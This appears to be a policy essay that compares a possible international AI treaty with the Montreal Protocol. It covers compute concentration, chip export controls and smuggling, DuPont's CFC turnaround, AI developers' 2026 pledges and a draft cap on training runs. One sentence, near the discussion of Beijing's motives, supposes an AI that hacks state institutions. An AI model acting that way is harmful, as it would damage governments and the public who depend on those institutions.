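A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though it expects their share to grow.

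| Layer | Main holders | Governments with most authority over it |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Leading AI chips, manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| AI chips, design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | United States |
| Data-centre compute | Five American companies own 71 per cent | United States, China and host countries such as Malaysia |
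| Frontier models, training | A small group of American and Chinese companies | United States, China |
| Published model weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | None can recall the copies |

### Which layer a treaty could limit

Control is most concentrated at the top of the table, but a cap on lithography machines or on TSMC's output would restrict every use of advanced chips. It would also take years to have much effect, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A limit on developers would be far more precise, but it would leave most of the world's chips outside the rule and available for others to train on. Nobody can apply a limit to model weights once they are published.

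The data-centre layer lies between these extremes, and controls on it could work roughly as CFC controls did. The parties could use TSMC's shipments to check how many chips exist, then hold each government responsible for how companies use the chips on its territory.

However, the main source of the shipment figures is in Taiwan, which could not join a UN treaty as a state because it is not a UN member and Beijing regards it as part of China. The Montreal Protocol faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Taiwan cut its CFCs without being a party, partly to protect its exporters from the protocol's trade bans. An AI treaty could also exempt a non-party that kept to the limits, but it would rely on that non-party for most of its evidence.

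If an AI treaty applied the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold for entry into force to shares of compute, the United States alone could block it, because it holds 72 per cent on Epoch's figures. The United States could also meet the threshold without China, which holds 10 per cent. China alone could block the treaty only if the threshold were above 90 per cent.

Negotiators could require both the United States and China to ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set this condition for 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it. An AI treaty that took effect without the United States or China would not bind that country's leading developers, so giving each a formal veto would add little to the power they already have.

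### Export controls since 2022

The United States has used its position in the supply chain against China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) builds on that rule. The bureau has said the controls are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, these additions aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

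In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and would have controlled exports of some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

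In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

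Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington never approved Nvidia's request to sell the more advanced Blackwell chips.

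Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as closing a way around existing controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100 chips. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

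Under the rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

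The American share of new compute has risen since 2022, but the controls explain only part of the increase because American companies have also been spending far more on data centres. Many restricted chips still reach China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. It separately estimated how many chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many are offered for sale inside China, and the two ranges overlapped. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

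The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting adds about another fifth of China's compute, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the title would therefore require stopping a bit more than half of it. How much the rule stops will depend on enforcement. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and doesn't yet clearly cover Chinese companies that rent inside the United States.

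### Why the controls differ from Montreal's trade bans

Export controls and the Montreal Protocol's trade bans both withhold something that outsiders want, but on very different terms. A country could escape the Protocol's bans by joining the treaty or by showing that it complied with the limits. China cannot escape American controls by restraining its AI development, because Washington has not offered that exchange. The controls therefore give Beijing no reason to join any agreement, and they encourage it to build its own supply.

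A trade ban also works best as a threat that members never have to carry out, as Barrett found for CFCs. The United States has enforced its chip controls for four years, which has given smugglers time to set up routes through other countries. If a treaty later imposed the same ban on non-parties, these routes would already exist.

A government deciding whether to join a treaty must also believe that members will keep their access to chips. American policy has given it little reason to. The US abandoned its January 2025 chip rules by May, made the H200 available in December, and added a new restriction within a year. US agencies have also worked against each other. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, reports that the Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent while the Pentagon listed the company as linked to China's military.

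The smuggling would complicate a treaty from the start, because verification would begin with each country declaring its chips. If Epoch's median estimate is right, an honest Chinese declaration would reveal that about a third of the country's compute had arrived in breach of American law, and could help American investigators find the suppliers. Chinese companies would therefore have a strong reason to leave out the smuggled chips, which are the ones inspectors would most need to know about. The parties could agree on an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but Congress would have to accept it at a time when it wants stricter enforcement.

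The controls have nevertheless created tools that a treaty could use. Licensing offices and customs codes already exist, and data centres now have to check who their customers are. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies to verify the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Because Nvidia has over 60 per cent of the market, it can impose such a check far more quickly than a hundred governments could legislate for one. But Beijing would hardly accept checks run by an American company under American law, so a treaty body would have to take them over or audit them.

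The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, much as Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. The H200 episode suggests that older chips wouldn't be enough. Chinese companies still want them (ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia), but the Chinese government has held up deliveries to the mainland. Newer chips would be a better offer, but supplying them would shrink the American lead that the controls are meant to protect.

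### Could the United States and China do it alone?

The concentration of AI compute and training is an argument for starting with an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries have received about 82 per cent of new AI compute since 2022, and their companies account for nearly all frontier training. American companies also own many of the chips located elsewhere. Two governments can agree on terms much faster than two hundred, and the others could join later.

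The remaining 18 per cent is still about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, based on Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million worldwide. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 11,600 of them, so the chips outside the two countries could in principle carry out about 265 such runs at once. In practice, they are scattered over many sites and most are busy with other work. But a treaty that set a ceiling on individual runs would have to cover any country with 11,600 chips in one place, however small its share of the world total.

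Daley's main example is a US–China agreement, but he calls the two-party version a simplification and says a real regime would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold roughly 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. If the United States and China capped training only within their own borders, developers from both countries could still train in Johor.

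The United States can cut off the supply of chips to data centres in Johor without Malaysia's signature. It claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and under the November rule it can make a foreign data centre's supply of chips depend on who its customers are. But these powers don't give inspectors the right to enter a building in Malaysia, and China would have to trust American officials to report what American companies were doing there.

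An agreement would still need only a few additional governments. It would have to include the Netherlands and South Korea, which have authority over lithography machines and much of the memory, and probably Japan, which supplies important chipmaking equipment and materials. It would also need some arrangement with Taiwan and the consent of Malaysia and a few other hosts. That is perhaps ten governments, about the same as the eleven whose ratifications brought the Montreal Protocol into force.

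The list would change, because a company can build a data centre in a new country within a few years. The parties could respond by supplying advanced chips only to countries that had joined and accepted inspections. Such a rule would resemble the Protocol's trade ban much more closely than the present controls do, since any host country could qualify. It would be strong as long as the members made nearly all the world's advanced chips.

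### What a Chinese chip industry would change

For now, China produces little AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

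Even if Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, it could still make enough chips for many more large training runs, and a compute ceiling depends on the absolute amount of compute. World AI capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If Nvidia's output grew that fast for two years, it would be nearly 11 times as large, and 1 per cent of it would be about 2.7 times as much compute as 4 per cent is now.

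Americans disagree about whether selling chips to China would slow its chip industry, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers in December that a complete ban would push China to expand its own production, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. He has an obvious financial interest in this view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has argued that selling chips would help China's chip industry.

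Beijing turned away American H200 chips to protect demand for Chinese ones, which counts against Huang's argument. It doesn't prove him wrong, because four years of controls may have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are easier to defend. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's limits largely to them, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called the equipment controls crucial to the American lead.

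A strong Chinese chip industry would make a treaty harder to enforce and verify. Members could no longer punish China for leaving by withholding chips, and China could supply chips to other countries that stayed out. TSMC's shipping records would no longer approximate the total number of advanced chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants, where China would have recent technology to protect.

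Self-sufficiency in chips might also make China more willing to sign. A government that relies on smuggled and rented chips risks losing them if it tells outsiders where they are, a risk it would not face with chips it made itself. But an agreement would then depend more on China's willingness to let inspectors in.

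## What private companies do to a treaty

Companies cannot join a treaty, so its limits bind them only through national law. Until a government passes that law, a company can legally exceed the limits. In September 1987 the European Community agreed to cut CFCs, but it took more than a year to put the cuts into its own law, as Falkner recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

A government can also restrict a company without a treaty. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 Anthropic had to take two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive, although the company did not think the government's security concern warranted it. A treaty adds a promise that other governments will impose similar rules on their own companies.

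Companies can help or obstruct a treaty long before it becomes law that applies to them. They lobby the ministers who negotiate it, and they usually know better than the negotiators which limits are feasible. CFC producers used this influence and knowledge to oppose controls for about twelve years and then, led by DuPont, to support them.

### DuPont from 1974 to 1988

After chemists linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, DuPont and other manufacturers funded a research programme costing $3 million to $5 million, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. DuPont also urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people, but pledged to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

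In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other consumer companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal limits on aerosols then came so quickly that DuPont had no time to bring a less harmful propellant to market.

DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Its scientists found several, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were still on sale. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits beyond aerosols. To oppose this, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The pressure then eased, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent and the Reagan administration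 had little interest in new rules. DuPont and ICI both stopped their research on alternatives in 1981, as Gareau (2010) notes in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*.

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 reopened the question. By then DuPont had better figures on CFC production, because it had helped its trade association set up a reliable reporting system. They showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in CFC use in American aerosols. In June 1986 two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The EPA said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

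Senior managers accepted his team's conclusion that production should not rise above its existing level. In September 1986, after the Alliance announced its own change of position, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

The EPA and environmental groups hoped to end CFC production within ten years, while DuPont preferred to take 20 to 30. It backed the 50 per cent cut agreed in Montreal because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out under American law. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

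The European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but wanted one that left room for growth. ICI was Britain's largest industrial company, and the British government resisted controls. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

On 15 March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs and aimed to do so by 2000. One of its vice-presidents had argued that if DuPont waited, a rival would announce first and take the credit.

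### Science, regulation and profit

DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) also gives scientists a large role. Using more than 35 interviews, he argues that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers who shared a view of the problem, persuaded officials and companies to act. In his account, the network influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the conditions in which other governments and firms had to decide.

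McFarland's seat on the panel is the sort of connection Haas has in mind, and the speed of the 1988 decision supports his argument. The 1986 decision fits it less well, because scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine caused the ozone hole, and DuPont continued to say that the evidence justified a limit but no immediate reduction.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap bulk chemicals with thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase: if a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs (an invented figure), a chemical costing ten times as much would add $18, or under 4 per cent. But nobody would buy the expensive chemical while the cheap one was available,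 so only governments could create the new market.

This explanation has weaknesses too. CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so neither losing nor replacing them would have changed the company much. The policy scholar Edward Parson, whose history of the ozone negotiations Gareau draws on, doubts that DuPont accepted the treaty to raise its profits. He points out that producers were still complaining in the early 1990s that some alternatives were expensive and imperfect. Falkner also rejects a purely economic account, because the producers had fought regulation for more than ten years and regarded the treaty as second best.

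Comparing DuPont with ICI helps to separate the motives. Both companies could read the same research, and Maxwell and Briscoe say European producers shared DuPont's long-term interest in substitutes. But the US government had already banned most CFC aerosols and new bills were pending in Congress, while ICI had a sympathetic government. DuPont changed its position in 1986, and ICI followed reluctantly.

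Hoechst, the largest German producer, fits the same pattern. It criticised calls for stricter rules until December 1988, when a parliamentary commission recommended a 95 per cent cut and Hoechst said it supported an eventual phase-out. The comparison is imperfect because the Europeans also had a large aerosol business left to lose. Even so, the prospect of national rules, which scientific findings had made believable, seems to best explain why DuPont moved when it did. Profit and the market share it had lost after the aerosol ban help explain why it then wanted those rules to apply worldwide.

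Producers outside the United States had their own reason to accept a treaty. Gareau observes that it spared them a possible American block on trade in CFC products.

### The price of the producers' support

After 1987 the producers gave practical help. Thirteen of them pooled their toxicity and environmental tests of the new chemicals, and DuPont's annual spending on substitutes rose to more than $45 million in 1989. In April 1989 Hoechst promised to stop CFC production by 1995. Falkner argues that such commitments changed what governments thought was possible, and that DuPont's 1988 announcement did more than any political or scientific event to open the way to a complete phase-out.

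The producers expected the parties to protect their new investments in return. Many of these were in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. In London in 1990 the parties adopted only a voluntary aim of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. ICI had invested more heavily in chlorine-free HFCs, and Britain and most of its neighbours later pressed for faster limits on HCFCs. The United States and France, home to the largest HCFC producers, held out for slower ones. On CFCs, the United States had been the one pressing for stricter limits.

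The new market also disappointed DuPont in some ways. Electronics companies found ways to do without its planned replacement for CFC-113. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and passed a law that would eventually ban HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. By 1993 DuPont wanted to stop making CFCs before some customers were ready. American car makers warned that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning, and the government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

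### Methyl bromide

The parties had a much harder time with methyl bromide, a gas that growers use to sterilise soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. They added it to the Protocol in 1992. The United States used the most, about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, or almost 40 per cent of the world total.

The scientific case for a ban was strong. One assessment for the Protocol estimated that eliminating methyl bromide by 2001 would reduce the excess chlorine in the atmosphere by 13 per cent, more than any other step then available. (Bromine also destroys ozone, and assessors convert it into an equivalent amount of chlorine.) But the manufacturers of methyl bromide had no plans to sell a substitute. Some of them sat on the expert committee that assessed alternatives, and Parson reports that they obstructed its work in a way that CFC producers never had once they were included. In 1995 most members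 thought that the parties could halve production by 2001, while a minority was split between those who thought production could end by then and those who thought only a cut of a few per cent was feasible.

In 1997 the parties agreed that richer countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with exemptions for "critical" uses. CFC uses could be exempted only if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on them, but for methyl bromide a government had only to find that doing without it would cause a significant market disruption.

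That standard suited American growers, who feared losing sales to competitors abroad, including China. In a study partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, economists estimated that a ban would hurt some growers and help competing regions. When the parties refused the American request for exemptions in 2003, the United States threatened to leave the treaty. Its delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that made such agreements possible. The parties gave way and allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year American use was supposed to end.

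In 2007 the American exemptions still came to more than 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union. By 2009 the United States accounted for over 90 per cent of the world total.

Gareau concludes that the Protocol succeeded with CFCs largely because the main producers could profit from the change. Methyl bromide is good evidence that producers' support was conditional, because its producers behaved very differently under the same treaty. It is weaker evidence that producers decide the outcome, because much of the resistance came from growers. Car makers and electronics companies had also resisted losing CFCs, but they had or found substitutes. The Protocol still had a large effect on methyl bromide. American exemptions in 2007 were about a fifth of the country's 1991 use, although that figure leaves out fumigation for quarantine and shipping, which the treaty allows.

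### What AI developers asked for in 2026

The leading AI developers asked for rules before governments threatened them with a treaty. At a lunch for G7 leaders in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do, according to SecurityWeek. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

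Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

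Companies can admit evaluators on their own, but coordinating on the pace of development is harder because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output. The CFC producers followed this rule by pooling safety tests and leaving production limits to the treaty. AI developers that wanted to slow down together would probably need a government's permission or a law that applied to all of them.

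OpenAI's request for national rules and Amodei's call for global cooperation could support each other or conflict. A developer that accepts strict rules at home has a reason to want the same rules abroad, as DuPont did. It can also urge its government to relax the rules because foreign competitors have none.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

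The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after President Macron hosted a meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and said others could still sign. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

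Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

| Companies | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | Not listed | Signed |
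| Chinese developers | Not listed | Not listed |

Only two companies are on both lists. The developers of the strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are on neither.

Governments and companies both signed the Paris call, but Global News describes it as non-binding, and BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how anyone would enforce it. The call's most specific promise is that frontier developers will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but it does not specify what should trigger a shutdown. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Even the first version of the Montreal Protocol gave each party a baseline, percentage limits and dates.

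Other promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Developers promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that now allows little testing could argue that it already complies. All the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little in a country whose authorities have set none. They also agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

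The published versions also differ on verification, which matters to a treaty. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas that urgently need results. The same sentence in the Canadian text lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

### Does any AI developer stand where DuPont stood?

DuPont made most of its money from other products. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models, so a limit on the most capable ones would threaten their whole business. Google, Meta and Microsoft look more like DuPont because they have other large sources of income. If independence from the regulated product were enough to make a company support international rules, Google and Meta would have been likelier than Anthropic and OpenAI to sign in Paris. The opposite happened, though a single non-binding declaration is weak evidence of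 what either pair would do with a treaty.

DuPont also had a more expensive product to sell once governments had removed the cheap one. A very capable AI model has no comparable safe substitute, but a rule against publishing dangerous model weights would have a similar commercial effect. Open-weight models are the cheap product, as AISI's hacking tests showed, and the closed models that American companies sell through monitored services are the expensive alternative. If governments restricted open models with dangerous abilities, some customers would have to pay for closed ones.

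The comparison with CFCs suggests that a rule on weights would hurt some companies. Small CFC producers could not compete in substitutes, and three American ones had sold their businesses by 1989. The losers under a rule on weights would include Chinese developers, whose government would have to consent to the treaty, and companies such as Hugging Face and Mistral AI that depend on open models. Both companies signed the Paris call, which asks developers only to acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

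Leading developers find a ceiling on training less attractive than a rule on weights, because a ceiling would let their rivals catch up. They therefore have more reason to favour audits and testing, which they can afford, than limits on capability. If evaluators, records and secure facilities cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and half for one earning $100 million. Common rules would then favour incumbents, unless the rules applied only to very large training runs, which small companies do not attempt.

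The threat of regulation is also weaker for AI than it was for CFCs in 1986. The EPA wanted a faster phase-out than DuPont did, whereas Trump has opposed international AI rules and preferred a voluntary accord. The directive that took Anthropic's models offline is a partial exception. An order aimed at one company helps its competitors, which gives that company a reason to prefer rules that apply to everyone. But American rules could solve that problem without a treaty. They would push American developers towards a treaty only if they were strict enough to put those developers at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors.

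Governments outside the United States may protect their own developers, as Britain protected ICI. Shortly before Canada signed the Paris call, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which also signed. The investment gives Canada better access to Cohere's plans and a financial reason to resist rules that would hold the company back.

### Self-interest

Many critics think that the companies' support demands little of them and serves their interests. On this view, companies offer pledges to persuade governments that laws are unnecessary, or ask for laws that only they can afford to obey. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards in the AI industry had failed before.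 The French group CeSIA said that the call was too weak. DuPont's record gives critics some grounds for suspicion. In 1974 it promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence warranted it, and for the next twelve years it disputed the evidence or lobbied for delay.

Others who want stricter rules endorsed the Paris call, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The ozone treaty also drew support from self-interested companies. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its supporters as a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and they advise regulators to find and recruit companies that would gain from a rule. DuPont expected to gain from the treaty and still helped to end CFC production. Environmentalists' and companies' interests overlapped enough for a treaty, but environmentalists had to keep fighting the same companies for years where their interests differed,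 as with HCFCs.

A company's self-interest is less of a problem if governments can go further than it wants. DuPont asked for a limit at existing production levels. The parties agreed to a 50 per cent cut in 1987 and, as research progressed, tightened this in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000. By then DuPont had little choice but to accept, because it had told its customers that CFC production would end. Methyl bromide producers had made no such commitment, and the American government sided with the growers who used the chemical.

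The AI pledges give governments less to build on. The promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators may be the most useful, because the two companies have already accepted the burden and would gain if Google, Meta and the Chinese developers had to bear it too. A law requiring the same of every frontier developer would test whether the two companies meant their promise. American officials could then press for similar access to Chinese laboratories, but Beijing would also want access to American ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have to decide whether to accept evaluators they had not chosen.

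## Proposed AI agreements and the properties they rely on

In 2023, many people who wanted international rules for AI looked for one world body to set them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), that search had faded less than a year later because the problems and the actors were too varied for a single institution, and many expected several overlapping ones instead. Current proposals vary widely. Some would stop large training runs, others would make governments show that they regulate their own companies, and the least demanding would only require a warning when something goes wrong.

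### A cap on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, is the most detailed draft. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely, and they think the halt might last for decades. They accept that this would mean giving up useful abilities, losing the United States' lead and risking leaks of secrets, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it.

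Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs uncontrolled. The ban would apply well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

A training run at the ban's threshold needs only about 116 chips for 100 days, too few to detect by satellite, so the draft depends on finding and counting chips. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites until engineers developed chips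 that could report on their own use.

The 16-chip limit protects the ban's threshold better than the approval threshold. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to pass the approval threshold of 10²², so an owner could break the approval rule without holding an illegal cluster. Ten owners who linked their chips over the internet without losing speed could reach the ban's threshold in about ten weeks.

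Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the monitoring ineffective. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough that governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

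The United States and China would form an executive council that could admit others, and the aim is for every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years. Members would refuse chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement and could impose sanctions. If that failed, they could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, wording broad enough to include sabotage.

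This design relies on the concentration of chipmaking in a handful of companies and on large training runs being less opaque than the rest of AI. Diffusion is the main threat to it. The draft also leaves existing chips intact, so a member that withdrew could quickly begin a banned training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might give other countries a decade or more to react. They decided against requiring this as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

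They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing has the political will to sign. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, attributes this to a lack of trust. It questions whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Lee suspects that some calls for restraint are attempts by market leaders to protect their position.

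AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that inspections of whole laboratories could enforce fairly detailed limits. It argues that China would have a strong incentive to agree if advanced AI threatened to cause intense instability and the United States slowed down at home and offered mutual audits. This addresses the worry about confirming compliance better than the worry about protecting secrets, since inspecting a whole laboratory reveals far more than counting its chips. The plan also requires the United States, as the leader, to move first. Lee is a little more hopeful about Beijing, which he thinks values social stability as much as catching up and would have strong reasons to control an AI that hacked state institutions.

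Scher and colleagues propose building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones, but bombs were not becoming a few times cheaper to build each year, as AI systems of a given capability are.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, by judging whether each government's rules and regulators meet agreed minimum standards. National regulators would deal with the companies, so international inspectors would not enter laboratories by default. The organisation could monitor firms for countries that lacked the staff and asked for help. The scheme covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for its armed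 forces or intelligence services.

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. After some lead time, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. States usually have to cooperate to punish an offender, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Under this rule, a state that failed to punish an offender would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by cooperating with each other.

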